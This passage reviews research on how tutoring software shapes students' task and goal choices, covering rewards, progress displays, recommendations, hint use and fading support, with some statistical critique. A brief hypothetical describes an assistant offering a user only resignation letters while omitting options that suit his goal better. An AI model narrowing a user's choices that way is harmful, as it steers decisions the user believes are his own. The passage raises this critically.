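Rewards can also affect which tasks learners choose. In two versions of Lynnette, students could repeat problems they had already solved, although small flags recommended new ones. One version also awarded stars for good performance, and students could earn more by repeating a problem. Of the 33 students with stars, 16 completed at least one repeated problem, compared with 7 of the 31 without. The group with stars scored significantly lower on the final test, averaging 46% against 52%.

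Long and Aleven assigned students to the two versions at random, and both groups had the same recommendations and the same problems to choose from, so the stars probably caused the difference. The stars gave students a new goal, collecting more stars, that competed with learning algebra.

A display of the student's progress can have a similar influence without offering any reward. Some tutors show students estimates of their skills, usually as a set of bars, which researchers call an open learner model. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (Borchers, Ooge and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies found such displays can improve learning when students also choose their tasks. It examines how the display affects what students want to practice.

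Researchers showed six middle school students mock-ups of a math app and interviewed each of them for an hour. Some versions had only a progress bar for each skill. Others also had forecasts of how the bars would change if the next problem went badly, as usual or perfectly. With only the bars, students often wanted to work on their weakest skills. With the forecasts, they paid more attention to skills they could soon finish.

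Four of the six also often chose tasks to keep a bar from going down. One expected never to pick a skill again if the app predicted a decrease, because that would show they were bad at it. The same student thought the tutor should step in when someone picks problems like 1 + 1.

The interviews covered only six students talking about an app that didn't exist yet, and they might act differently when using it. All six saw the designs in the same order, which may have affected their answers. Still, the interviews suggest that a designer can change what students want to practice without removing any options.

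### Simulating learners who choose badly

A designer might want to restrict options only for students who choose badly. Testing many such restrictions in real classes would be expensive and could waste students' time. In *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026) tested them on simulated learners instead. They based the simulation on records from 261 students who had used two math tutors, one for solving equations and one for interpreting graphs.

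Each run had 1,000 simulated learners. Each learner picked a skill to practice, and the software picked a problem that used it. A statistical model gave the chance of getting each step right, based on the learner's ability, the difficulty of the skill and the amount of earlier practice. Bayesian knowledge tracing then updated the mastery estimates, and the cycle normally continued until the estimate for every skill had passed 95%.

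Noh and colleagues compared eight strategies for picking a skill. A learner might start with the weakest skill or the one closest to mastery, finish one skill before moving on, alternate between skills, or pick at random. The other three use forecasts like those in the mock-ups to select the skill with the largest expected gain, the highest expected level after practice, or the smallest loss if things go badly.

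The researchers measured overpractice, which is how often learners practice a skill after they have mastered it. Some overpractice is unavoidable, because a problem that a student needs for one skill usually involves others she has already mastered. The equation problems involved 5.7 skills on average, and the graph problems 8.6.

Seven of the strategies led to little overpractice. The exception was the cautious one, which minimizes the possible loss. For the ninth-grader, a mistake just short of mastery would have lowered her estimate a lot, but a mistake at 0.999 would have lowered it only to 0.994. A student can therefore protect her bars by practicing what she already knows.

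| Strategy and restriction | Overpractice, equations | Overpractice, graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven other strategies, no restriction | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Cautious, no restriction | 30.3 | 28.9 |
| Cautious, only skills just below mastery | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Cautious, only skills far from mastery | 12.9 | 14.5 |
| Cautious, any skill but harder problems | 2.0 | About 25 to 29 |

Offering only skills just below mastery almost completely solved the problem in both subjects. Giving harder problems worked for equations, but Noh and colleagues' charts show it helped very little with graphs. Restricting the choice of skills had little effect on most of the other strategies, so efficient learners would lose little time. Noh and colleagues conclude that designers should aim restrictions at the students who need them.

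That would be harder in a classroom than in the simulation. Noh and colleagues gave each simulated learner a strategy, so they knew which ones were choosing badly, whereas a real tutor would have to infer this from a student's choices. It is also unclear how many real students are this cautious. The paper's evidence that they exist is its interviews with six students, none of whom applied the rule anywhere near as strictly as the simulated learners.

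The simulation and the interviews also support different conclusions about which skills students should practice. Borchers and colleagues welcomed the shift toward nearly mastered skills because they expected it to lead to mastery sooner. In the simulation, starting with the weakest skill produced the least overpractice for equations (1.3), and starting with the skill closest to mastery produced the second most, behind the cautious strategy. These differences are small, but they give no reason to steer students away from their weaknesses.

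The simulation can't show how restrictions affect motivation, because simulated learners never get bored or annoyed, change strategy, or give up on a hard problem. A real student who wants something easy after a bad day might close the program if the list has nothing easy on it. Noh and colleagues acknowledge that conspicuous restrictions could make students feel less independent and reduce their motivation. Overpractice is also an imperfect measure of waste. Knowledge tracing doesn't account for forgetting, so the simulation counts a useful review of last month's work as unnecessary.

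### Felt control and actual control

Since choosing from a list has had so little effect on test scores, the main argument for it is that learners like to feel in control. Some experiments suggest that this feeling can be useful even when the choice is trivial. Corbalan and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Cordova and Lepper in which children played a computer game that taught arithmetic. Those who could choose details such as the characters' names scored significantly higher on a later test than those who couldn't. Corbalan and colleagues also cite a study in which learners who could control the pace of a lesson learned more efficiently, although they rarely used the controls.

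The genetics experiment included a questionnaire on how much control the students with short lists felt they had, but the answers were too inconsistent to use. So Corbalan and colleagues could only assume that varied problems had made students feel more in control.

From the second level of difficulty upward, the dietetics program had 60 tasks, but a student with a short list could actually choose from only three. Those three were equally difficult and gave the same amount of help. She could decide whose diet to analyze, but the software had already determined everything that affected how much she would learn. Corbalan and colleagues hadn't told the students how it selected the tasks, so the students couldn't know what it had left out.

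Corbalan and colleagues' original model measures the learner's control by the length of the list, which can be misleading because control also depends on how the options differ. Two tasks of different difficulty would have given the dietetics students more control over their learning than ten tasks that differed only in the people they were about.

Corbalan Perez (2008), in *Shared control over task selection*, argues that learners can control task features they are able to notice and handle, but shouldn't control those beyond their knowledge. Beginners notice surface features most easily, so designers who follow this advice will tend to give them the choices that matter least. This may well be good teaching, but it can leave students thinking they decide more than they do.

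Sometimes a learner's choice has no effect. Kooi and colleagues had to exclude one of their three math topics because its problems varied too little in difficulty. Children who asked for easier problems on that topic didn't get them, because the database had none. They could still press the button, and could tell it had no effect only by noticing that the problems stayed just as hard. Noh and colleagues leave open whether students would notice the restrictions in their simulation, some of which would be invisible.

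In a tutor, this usually does little harm, because every task on the list, and nearly every task left off it, serves a goal the school has set openly. But an assistant's list can leave out options that would serve the user's goal better. Suppose the assistant offers the man who missed his promotion three resignation letters, one formal, one warm and one brief. He can compare them carefully and pick the one that sounds most like him, and he may feel he has made the decision himself. But all three letters say he is leaving, and the assistant hasn't offered him a letter asking to meet with his manager.

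## How often learners follow a tutor's suggestions, and what following shows

The dietetics students with short lists had to choose one of the three tasks offered. Other tutors leave every task open and only mark or recommend some, so learners can ignore the advice and researchers can count how often they follow it. It is easy to overestimate the advice's influence from this count, because many learners would have done the suggested task anyway.

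### Compliance and the suggestion effect

Suppose 200 similar learners are about to choose their next task. The tutor picks 100 at random and suggests that they practice fractions, and 70 do. The other 100 see the same menu with no suggestion, and 55 practice fractions anyway.

Compliance is 70%. The suggestion effect is how much more often people choose an option because the system suggested it, compared with similar people who got no suggestion. Here it is 70 − 55 = 15 percentage points. About 55 of the 70 who complied would have practiced fractions anyway, so the suggestion changed the choice of only the other 15. Nobody can tell which 15, because nobody can see what each learner would have done without the suggestion.

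A suggestion can have high compliance and no effect. If 95% of learners read the next chapter when a tutor suggests it, but 95% would have read it anyway, the effect is zero. An unpopular review exercise might get only 20% compliance, but if 2% of learners would have chosen it unprompted, the effect is 18 percentage points, which is larger than in the fractions example.

Even the 15-point effect is uncertain, because with 100 learners in each group, the data would be compatible with an effect of anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

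### Marked links

InterBook is an online textbook that puts a colored bullet next to each link. Green marks a page the student is ready for and hasn't learned yet, red a page she lacks the background for, and white a page with nothing new. She can open any page. Brusilovsky and Eklund, in *A Study of User Model Based Link Annotation in Educational Hypermedia*, tested the bullets with 25 trainee teachers in Sydney, who read a chapter on databases and then one on spreadsheets. One randomly chosen group saw the real colors in the first chapter, and the other group saw them in the second. Each group saw only green bullets in its other chapter.

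The students mostly ignored the marked links. They took about 80% of their steps with the Continue and Back buttons, which had no bullets. For the remaining steps, the paper gives an agreement rate instead of a compliance rate:

(green − red) / (green + red + white)

Each color stands for the number of pages of that kind the student opened. A student who opened six green pages, two red and two white would score 0.4. The rate depends partly on which links were available, since a student clicking at random would score well on a page full of green links.

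A few students kept opening red pages on purpose. Students who had seen the red bullet spent significantly longer on these pages than students who opened them without a warning. The advice had apparently changed how they read even though they had refused it, and a compliance rate would not measure this effect.

The experiment doesn't show that the colors affected learning either way. Students averaged 6.41 on the database test with the colors and 7.12 without them. On the spreadsheet test, the group with colors did slightly better, 8.10 against 7.77. Brusilovsky and Eklund describe the first difference as a statistically significant harm, but the test statistic they report is −0.37, and with 25 students it would have to be above about 2 or below about −2 to be significant.

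A study of QuizGuide comes closer to measuring the effect of suggestions. QuizGuide offers optional quizzes for a university course in C programming and marks each topic with a target with zero to three arrows in it. More arrows mean the student has shown more knowledge of the topic, so she should usually choose topics with few arrows. The target's color shows how relevant the topic is to the current lecture.

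In *Evaluation of Topic-based Adaptation and Student Modeling in QuizGuide*, Sosnovsky and Brusilovsky followed the course for four semesters and introduced the targets in the middle of the third. They used the logs of the first two semesters to work out which targets those students would have seen. This gave them a baseline, the share of "good" choices students made with no advice.

| What counts as a good choice | Without targets | With targets | Difference |
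|---|---|---|---|
| Any topic except those with the most arrows | 55% | 69% | 14 points |
| Only a topic with the fewest arrows | 23% | 39% | 16 points |

The first row is almost the same as the invented example. Students with targets made this kind of choice 69% of the time, and students without targets made it 55% of the time, so someone who knew only the 69% might wrongly think the targets guided most choices.

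The differences are large for a few small icons, but the icons may not explain all of them. The comparison covers only 39 students without targets and 31 who had them in later semesters. The students with targets also answered about twice as many questions, which changed how many arrows their topics had and therefore how easy it was to make a "good" choice. But they could still open quizzes from the old course page, which had no targets, and most of them sometimes did. This may have made the targets look less influential than they were.

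In a questionnaire, 73% of students agreed that they usually favored topics with fewer arrows, and 64% agreed that they followed the colors. Some of the others found the targets informative but preferred to decide for themselves. On a ten-question test, students improved by 6.55 points in semesters with targets and by 5.77 points in semesters without them, a statistically significant difference.

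In *Guiding students to the right questions*, Hsiao, Sosnovsky and Brusilovsky studied the same targets in JavaGuide, a system used in a Java course. They compared one semester without targets to two with them. Slightly more than half of each class used the quizzes, 57 students in all. These students attempted an average of 81 questions without the targets, and 126 and 144 in the two semesters with them. The share of correct answers rose from 43% to 58% and then 67%. The paper doesn't report how often students chose the topics that the targets favored, so its results don't show how far students followed the advice.

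### Recommendations with reasons

A tutor can also recommend particular exercises and explain why. JP3, a system for practicing Java, puts a red star on three activities in each topic. It favors problems that build on concepts the student already knows and introduce ones she doesn't. Barria-Pineda, Akhuseyinoglu and Brusilovsky (2023), in *Adaptive Navigational Support and Explainable Recommendations in a Personalized Programming Practice System*, gave these stars to everyone in a university course but randomly varied the explanations. One group got no explanations, another saw them when moving the mouse over a starred activity, and the third had to click "Why?" to see them.

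Among students given explanations, a median of 43% of the coding problems they opened were recommended, compared with 28% among students not given them. There was no such difference for easier problems, in which students only fill in missing lines. The explanations also did not lead students to attempt more coding problems.

The 15-point gap is the effect of explaining a recommendation. The researchers would have needed a group without stars to find the effect of recommending. The percentages are shares of the problems students opened, so they aren't compliance rates. A student who opened only one problem all term would score 100% if it was starred, despite having ignored every other star.

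Barria-Pineda and colleagues analyzed only the 67 of 208 enrolled students who had attempted at least two coding problems. They applied this rule after random assignment, so if the explanations affected who stayed active, the remaining groups may have differed in other ways too.

Even an explanation without content may make learners more likely to accept a suggestion. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert randomly divided 37 Belgian students aged 13 to 18 into three groups on a math website called Wiski. After each of five exercises, the site recommended three more, and students could choose one or return to the full list. One group saw a real explanation, including how many attempts the site expected them to need. Another was told only that the site's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The third saw no explanation.

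Students most often took the first exercise on the list. Both groups that got an explanation, real or empty, accepted significantly more recommendations than the group that got none. A randomly chosen student with the real explanation would have accepted more than a randomly chosen student with no explanation about 83% of the time. For the empty explanation, the figure was about 73%. The real explanation significantly increased trust in the site on a measure that combined several questions, but the empty one didn't. So students may follow advice more often without learning anything about it or trusting its source more. These are early findings, because each group had only 12 or 13 students, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone learned more math.

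A later version of Wiski let students change the recommendations themselves. It rates students and exercises the way chess players are rated, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + 10^((exercise rating − student rating) / 400))

The site looks for exercises that a student has about a 70% chance of solving. After each pair of exercises, a slider let students raise or lower their own rating by up to 10%. A student with a rating of 1,500 would normally get exercises rated around 1,353. If she raised her rating to 1,650, she would get exercises rated around 1,503, and her real chance of solving them would fall to 50%. If she lowered it to 1,350, her chance would rise to 85%.

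*Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (Ooge, Dereu and Verbert, 2023) reports a randomized experiment on the slider with 76 adolescents. The slider alone didn't significantly change their trust in the site, but adding a chart of the slider's effect increased that trust. Students seemed to set themselves reasonable challenges. The experiment didn't measure learning, and it has no compliance rate because students couldn't turn down individual exercises.

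Some adolescents want a say in which exercises they do, even when they like the recommendations. In *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues, 2024), five of the first six students interviewed wanted to repeat exercises or pick some themselves. One of them misread a chart explaining the recommendations, mistook the dots for other students when they stood for exercises, and concluded that the site was comparing students. A student like this might follow a recommendation for a reason unrelated to how the site chose it.

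Few studies test whether explained recommendations help students learn. Dai, Takami and colleagues point out in *Beyond recommendation acceptance* that earlier research mostly measured whether students accepted the recommendations.

### Refusing help and gaming the tutor

Students can also ignore a tutor's help or use it to avoid thinking. *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems*, by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, describes both habits among students using the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, which gives hints on request. The first hints explain the reasoning, and the last one practically gives the answer.

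After several errors in a row, students who hadn't yet looked at a hint were more likely to guess again than to ask for one. They also rarely opened the tutor's glossary of theorems. Researchers call this help avoidance. When students did ask for hints, they went to the last one 82% of the time, often clicking quickly past the explanations.

Clicking through hints to get the answer is a form of gaming the system, or exploiting a tutor's help and feedback to get through problems without learning. Students who game the system usually learn less, but a few seem to use the last hint, which gives the answer, as a worked example and try to explain to themselves why the answer is right. In one analysis, students who spent longer on the last hint learned more. Counting hints would not distinguish students who study the answer from those who copy it and move on.

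Koedinger and colleagues built a second tutor, the Help Tutor, to improve these habits. It displayed messages suggesting that a student take a hint when a step looked too hard for her, or slow down when she was rushing. In two classroom experiments, students with the Help Tutor used help more appropriately in some respects, but they learned no more geometry than students without it. They also made no better choices about help at the start of a new step, before the Help Tutor had given feedback. They seem to have followed the messages without forming the habit.

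The team also tried to discourage gaming with Scooter, an animated character that looked angry when students gamed and gave them extra exercises on whatever they had skipped. Observers saw 18% of students who had Scooter gaming, compared with 33% of those who didn't, but the difference was only marginally significant. Average learning didn't differ between the two groups. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that students who stopped gaming may have turned to other poor strategies. Students who received Scooter's interventions generally disliked him.

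Without guidance, students may also choose work that is too easy or too hard. Hsiao and colleagues grouped the JavaGuide students by their scores on a test at the start of the course and measured how often each group attempted easy and complex questions.

| Students | Questions | Attempts per question, no targets | Attempts per question, with targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Easy | 1.00 | 1.97 |
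| Weaker | Complex | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Stronger | Easy | 1.83 | 1.43 |
| Stronger | Complex | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Without targets, the stronger students spent much of their effort on easy questions, and the weaker ones tried complex questions almost as often as easy ones. With targets, each group worked more at its own level. But only nine stronger students worked without targets and five with them, so a few individuals could have produced much of this pattern.

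### Comparing followers with non-followers

Learners choose whether to follow a tutor's advice, and those who follow it may differ from those who don't in many other ways. Comparing how well the two groups did is therefore usually a misleading way to judge the advice.

The fractions example shows how far wrong the comparison can go. Imagine that the task is worthless and no one learns anything from it. The 55 learners who would practice fractions anyway are keener, and score 0.5 standard deviations higher than everyone else whatever they do. In the group that saw the suggestion, the 70 followers consist of these 55 and the 15 whom it moved. Their average advantage over the 30 non-followers is

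(55 × 0.5 + 15 × 0) / 70 = 0.39 standard deviations

A researcher who compared followers with non-followers would conclude that the worthless task was very effective. Comparing all 100 learners who saw the suggestion with all 100 who didn't would correctly show no difference, because both groups contain the same proportion of keen learners.

Several of the studies use this kind of comparison to support at least one of their claims. In the InterBook experiment, students whose choices matched the colors more often scored higher on the database test, with a correlation of 0.67. Brusilovsky and Eklund conclude that the colors help those who choose to follow them. But the correlation could also arise because attentive students both notice colored bullets and study harder. At most 12 students saw the colors for that chapter.

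Brusilovsky and Eklund also calculated how closely the other group's page choices agreed with the colors it couldn't see. In that group, agreement had a correlation of −0.38 with test scores, so good students don't seem to have picked the recommended pages by themselves. That weakens one alternative explanation, but good students might still be the ones who pay attention to advice when they can see it.

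The QuizGuide results show even more clearly why comparing students who follow suggestions with those who don't can mislead. In the semesters with targets, students who mostly used them answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 36% for those who mostly used the old course page. Sosnovsky and Brusilovsky treat this as good evidence that the targets helped students choose topics wisely. Yet the overall success rate was 42% in the semesters with targets and 43% in those without. They suggest that the earlier students' stronger background in C may have hidden a benefit, which is possible. But the results would also fit if the targets made no difference to success and better students simply preferred them. Their comparisons of topic choices and test gains between semesters avoid this problem because they include students who ignored the targets.

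Hsiao and colleagues argue that JavaGuide's targets improved learning because they led students to attempt more questions, and students who attempted more did better on class quizzes. The link between attempts and quiz scores comes from comparing more active students with less active ones, who may have differed in motivation from the start.

Barria-Pineda and colleagues make a similar argument for JP3. Students who more often kept at recommended problems until they solved them scored higher on the final test, even after adjustment for their starting scores. This may mean that the recommendations were good, or that students who finish what they start also do well on tests. The paper doesn't compare the test gains of students with and without explanations, which would have been a fairer test because students were randomly assigned to those groups.

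The students who received the most extra exercises from Scooter started behind their classmates and had caught up by the end. These exercises weren't assigned at random either, since students got them for gaming the tutor. This comparison is still somewhat more convincing than the others, because students who gamed a lot without Scooter fell further behind.

### Estimating the benefit for learners who were moved

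Random suggestions make it possible to estimate how much a task helped the learners who did it because of the suggestion. Suppose now that the task in the fractions example is useful, and that the 100 learners who saw the suggestion score 0.06 standard deviations higher on average than the 100 who didn't. That looks tiny, but the suggestion changed what only 15 of them did. If the other 85 gained nothing from it, the whole difference comes from those 15:

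0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4 standard deviations per learner moved

Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It doesn't measure how much the task helps the 55 who would have practiced fractions anyway or the 30 who refused. Their benefit may be larger or smaller.

The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that students are randomly assigned to see the suggestion. If a teacher instead gives it to students who seem ready, the two groups may differ before anyone has practiced.

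The suggestion must also affect scores only through the choice of task. If half of the 0.06 came from learners working harder on everything because they saw the suggestion, the benefit of the task itself would be 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.2.

Finally, the suggestion must not drive anyone away from the task. Some teenagers may avoid fractions because a tutor recommended them. Suppose that, out of 100 learners, the suggestion attracts 20, who each gain 0.4, and puts off five, who each miss a gain of 1.0. The suggestion effect is still 15 points, but the average score rises by only (20 × 0.4 − 5 × 1.0) / 100 = 0.03. The formula then gives 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.2, even though the task would have helped each of these 25 learners by at least 0.4.

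Even when all three assumptions hold, the estimate needs a lot of data. Dividing by 0.15 multiplies any error in the difference between the groups by nearly seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06, a researcher would need about 4,400 learners in each group. The QuizGuide study, the largest of those on links and recommendations, analyzed data from 97 students in total.

The formula can give a misleading result when the data don't suit it, as with QuizGuide. In the semesters with targets, students gained about 0.36 standard deviations more and made 14 to 16 percentage points more good choices. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that going from no good choices to only good ones is worth more than two standard deviations, which is far too much to expect from picking better quiz topics. The semesters weren't randomly assigned, and students with targets also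 answered about twice as many questions, so much of their gain could have come from the extra practice.

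## Tutors that help set goals, and what remains when they withdraw

A student who turns down a recommended exercise is still working toward the course's goal. Some tutors help earlier, when she is deciding what to work toward, which is closer to what an assistant does when a user is unsure what he wants. She will eventually have to set goals without the software, so it matters whether she gets better at setting them or only does it well with help.

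### Agreeing on subgoals in MetaTutor

MetaTutor uses pages of text and diagrams to teach college students about the human circulatory system. Each student has a fixed overall goal, which is to learn as much as possible about the topic in the time available. Before reading, the student divides this goal into subgoals with the help of Pam the Planner, one of four on-screen characters. The other three help the student find her way around, ask her to check her understanding, and suggest study techniques such as summarizing.

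Bouchet, Harley and colleagues describe how this works in *Clustering and Profiling Students According to their Interactions with an Intelligent Tutoring*. The student types a subgoal in her own words, and the software compares it with seven "ideal" subgoals that its designers consider neither too broad nor too specific. If her subgoal is related to one of these, Pam guides her toward it, and she can accept the change or try again. She starts reading once she has three suitable subgoals, or two in some later experiments.

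*Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* (Azevedo, Bouchet and colleagues, 2022) lists the seven subgoals: the path of blood flow, the heartbeat, the parts of the heart, the blood vessels, the components of blood, the purposes of the system, and its malfunctions. Each has a set of keywords for matching. If a student types "the heart", for example, her subgoal is too broad because it covers at least two of the seven. "How lungs absorb oxygen" would be largely off topic.

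The software's judgments of proposals are close to people's. *Computational aspects of the intelligent tutoring system metatutor* (2010) reports an average kappa of 0.77 between the two, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A MetaTutor student can type anything, but she can only end up with one of 35 sets of three subgoals. The dietetics students could see that they had three tasks to choose from, whereas she sees an empty box and may think her subgoals are more her own than they are. If she wants to know why her grandfather has high blood pressure, Pam might lead her to "malfunctions of the circulatory system", which might not cover what she wanted to learn.

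Harley, Taub and colleagues (2018) found in *Let's Set Up Some Subgoals* that students followed Pam's prompts and feedback most of the time. Subgoals that a student and Pam worked out together were generally associated with larger learning gains than subgoals set with less collaboration. However, this comparison is only descriptive, and the students who collaborated may have been better prepared to begin with.

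Bouchet and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 51 MetaTutor students into three groups by how they had used the software. The group that worked on the most subgoals, and switched between them most often, was also the best prepared, with the highest scores on the test taken before the session.

*Can Scaffolds from Pedagogical Agents Influence Effective Completion of Sub-Goals during Learning* provides stronger evidence that the characters help. It compared 60 undergraduates, some with the characters' prompts and feedback and some without. Those who received the prompts and feedback scored higher on quizzes about their subgoals and spent more of their reading on relevant pages. But the prompts continued throughout the session, so the benefit may have little to do with how the students set their subgoals at the start.

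Feedback seems to matter more than prompting alone. In *The effectiveness of pedagogical agents' prompting and feedback in facilitating co-adapted learning*, Azevedo, Landis and colleagues (2012) found that students who got both prompts and feedback learned more efficiently than those who got only prompts or neither.

### Prompting more often

Bouchet, Harley and Azevedo (2013), in *Impact of Different Pedagogical Agents' Adaptive Self-regulated Prompting Strategies on Learning*, tested how often MetaTutor should prompt students. Twenty students got about one prompt every ten minutes throughout an hour of study. Another 20 got about three and a half every ten minutes at first, then fewer as they responded to prompts or used study techniques without being asked. For 12 of these 20, prompts could become more likely again if the student ignored a suggestion or misjudged a page.

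The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student whose score rises from 60% to 80% has a gain of 0.2 / 0.4 = 50%. The gain includes only questions about each student's two subgoals, so it doesn't measure learning about the rest of the topic.

| Measure | Constant, infrequent prompts | Frequent prompts that tapered off |
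|---|---|---|
| Prompted activities per 10 minutes, first half hour | 0.95 | 3.47 |
| Prompted activities per 10 minutes, second half hour | 0.82 | 2.05 |
| Unprompted activities per 10 minutes, first half hour | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| Unprompted activities per 10 minutes, second half hour | 0.95 | 2.22 |
| Average learning gain | 41% | 58% |
| Satisfaction with Sam, who suggests study techniques (out of 7) | 4.65 | 3.45 |
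| Students who wanted fewer prompts from Sam | 20% | 70% |

Bouchet and colleagues conclude that frequent, adaptive prompting is efficient even though students like it less. The prompting clearly led students to use more study techniques, but the difference in learning gains wasn't statistically significant. Students were significantly less satisfied with the character Sam, but not with Mary, who asks them to check their understanding. The two prompting schedules differed both in frequency and in whether they adapted to the student, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more prompts from the effect of better-timed ones.

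Students were bad at noticing how the prompting changed. In the group with tapering prompts, 35% said Sam's prompts had become less frequent, and 30% said they had become more frequent. Asking users may therefore be a poor way to find out how much a system pushes them.

Unprompted activity rose from 1.82 to 2.22, but the rise wasn't statistically significant and prompts were still arriving when the hour ended, so it is weak evidence that a habit was forming.

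A larger experiment appears to point the other way. In *Investigating Pedagogical Agents' Scaffolding of Self-Regulated Learning in Relation to Learners' Subgoals*, Dever, Wiedbusch and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 118 undergraduates to use MetaTutor with or without prompts and feedback. They report that learners depended more on the characters to prompt study techniques as the session went on, and they found only mixed evidence that the characters taught students to use these techniques on their own.

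But the characters also prompted more as students spent longer on the task. More frequent prompting increases the share of activities that are prompted, even if students are just as capable of acting alone as before. Bouchet and colleagues' software tapered its prompts, and the share fell. In both experiments, the pattern partly reflects the tutor's rules for prompting, and the only way to see what students would do without prompts is to stop prompting them.

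### A chatbot for weekly goals

MetaTutor influences what students aim for within a single session. A chatbot tested in the Netherlands instead worked on how students formulated their goals. In *Scaling goal-setting interventions in higher education using a conversational agent* (Martins Van Jaarsveld, Wong and colleagues, 2025), 78 university students set one academic goal a week for five weeks, and the chatbot accepted whatever goal they typed.

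The researchers randomly assigned students to four groups. One group got guidance, which asked for goals that were specific, measurable, important and planned. Another got feedback from the second week on, explaining which of these four qualities had been weakest in their previous goal and how to improve it. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. The feedback was not fully automatic, since two researchers scored the goals each week and the scores determined which prewritten message each student saw.

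Each quality was worth up to two points, for a maximum of eight. The goal "Study statistics" would score close to zero, while "Do the ten regression exercises on Tuesday evening, because the exam covers them" would score much higher.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and feedback | 4.53 | 3.81 | 4.22 | 4.19 | 3.74 |
| Guidance only | 3.19 | 3.76 | 3.24 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
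| Feedback only | 0.82 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 2.29 | 2.58 |
| Neither | 0.87 | 1.16 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Martins Van Jaarsveld and colleagues conclude that guidance worked immediately but its effect faded, while feedback had a delayed benefit that grew over time. The weekly averages support the claim about feedback better than the claim about guidance. With feedback alone, average quality tripled, and by the last week it was significantly higher than in the group with no help. With guidance alone, average quality fell by only 0.25 points between the first week and the last, although the drop from its week 2 peak was larger. Average quality fell by 0.79 points in the group with both, which the paper describes as stable.

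The first week also shows how much chance can matter in groups of about 20. The two groups with guidance had received the same treatment by then, because feedback hadn't started, yet their averages differed by 1.34 points. In the last week they differed by 0.80, so it is hard to tell how much feedback added for students who already had guidance.

Setting better goals didn't help students achieve them. Each week, students rated from 1 to 5 how fully they had achieved the previous week's goal, and overall these ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. Goal quality and achievement were almost uncorrelated (0.08). Achievement correlated strongly with how much students said they had worked on the goal (0.86), which the chatbot hadn't changed.

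The ratings are a weak measure, because a student who plans to "study more" can easily decide that she has, while a precise goal is easier to fail. This difference might have hidden a benefit of the chatbot, but the researchers didn't collect grades or test scores that could have revealed one.

The chatbot is a useful model for assistants because it gave advice on the form of a goal and left its content to the student. An assistant could do the same for the man who missed his promotion by asking what he wants from work and by when, without bringing up resignation. But advice on form can still influence content. Someone who has to make every goal measurable may replace "understand statistics" with "finish ten exercises", which is easier to check but may be less worthwhile.

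Any decline in the guided goals also happened while students were still receiving guidance. The experiment ended right after the fifth goal, so nobody knows what kind of goals these students set in the sixth week.

### Three outcomes after the help ends

Once the tutor is gone, a student may keep using a better way of choosing that she adopted while working with it. She may instead have come to depend on the tutor and choose worse without it than if she had never used it. Or the tutor may have no lasting effect, and she chooses as she would have anyway.

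In a hypothetical study, students choose suitable problems 40% of the time before they use a tutor and 70% of the time while it advises them. The tutor then stops giving advice, and a researcher compares these students with similar students who never had it.

| Outcome | Suitable choices after the advice stops | Similar students who never had advice |
|---|---|---|
| Better way of choosing | 65% | 45% |
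| Nothing persists | 45% | 45% |
| Dependence | 30% | 45% |

All three groups reached 70% with the tutor, so a researcher can't distinguish the outcomes from that period alone. The researcher also has to measure how well students choose without help afterwards and compare them with students who never had the tutor. Without that comparison group, the rise from 40% to 45% in the second row might look like a lasting benefit, when students simply improved with practice. The same test works for an assistant, provided someone can say what a good choice is.

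The test should also use new material, because a student who saw the tutor recommend fractions ten times may pick fractions again without knowing why. In *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues evaluate the Help Tutor, which coached geometry students on using hints. They list students' later use of help and their later learning as goals separate from learning geometry with the tutor.

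Some students may choose just as well as the comparison group when they have to choose on their own, and still ask the tutor for advice whenever they can. They rely on the tutor without having lost any ability to choose for themselves. To find them, a researcher would have to make the advice optional and count how often each student asks for it.

### Habits that outlast the feedback

The Help Tutor provides some of the best evidence that a better habit can persist. *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) reports two classroom studies. In the first, with 58 students, the Help Tutor improved how students used hints while it was running. In the second, with 67 students, the improvement continued for a month after the support ended, while the students were learning new geometry topics.

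This is more encouraging than the earlier finding that students followed the Help Tutor's messages without forming a habit. But besides the messages, students in the second study had lessons on how to use help and practiced judging what they knew. These may have produced the lasting change, since they gave students reasons they could apply later, whereas a message to take a hint only deals with the problem on the screen.

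Students adopted a better way of using hints in that software, but the habit didn't persist outside it. The support didn't improve how they used help on paper or lead them to learn more geometry.

In *Scaffolding and Fading Problem Selection in SQL-Tutor*, Mitrovic and Martin (2003) tried to hand the choice of problems over to students. SQL-Tutor teaches a language for querying databases. Students who started out knowing little got help choosing what kind of problem to do next, and later chose alone. Mitrovic and Martin found that they kept making good choices after the help ended. Of the tutoring studies described so far, this one comes closest to showing that people can learn to choose their own tasks from a system that once helped them choose.

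In such a study, whether a choice counts as good depends on the tutor's model of what the student knows. A student who has learned to choose as the tutor would may have learned to choose well, or may have learned the tutor's mistakes. To tell which, researchers would need an outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the student's score on a test some months later.

A tutor that withdraws help gradually, rather than all at once, can observe how the student copes and slow down if she struggles. MetaTutor can already do something similar. Azevedo and colleagues explain that its prompts become less frequent when a student uses study techniques correctly, and decrease even faster when she starts using them unasked. A tutor on a fixed schedule might withdraw help from a student who had never learned to do without it.

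### The Turkish school experiment

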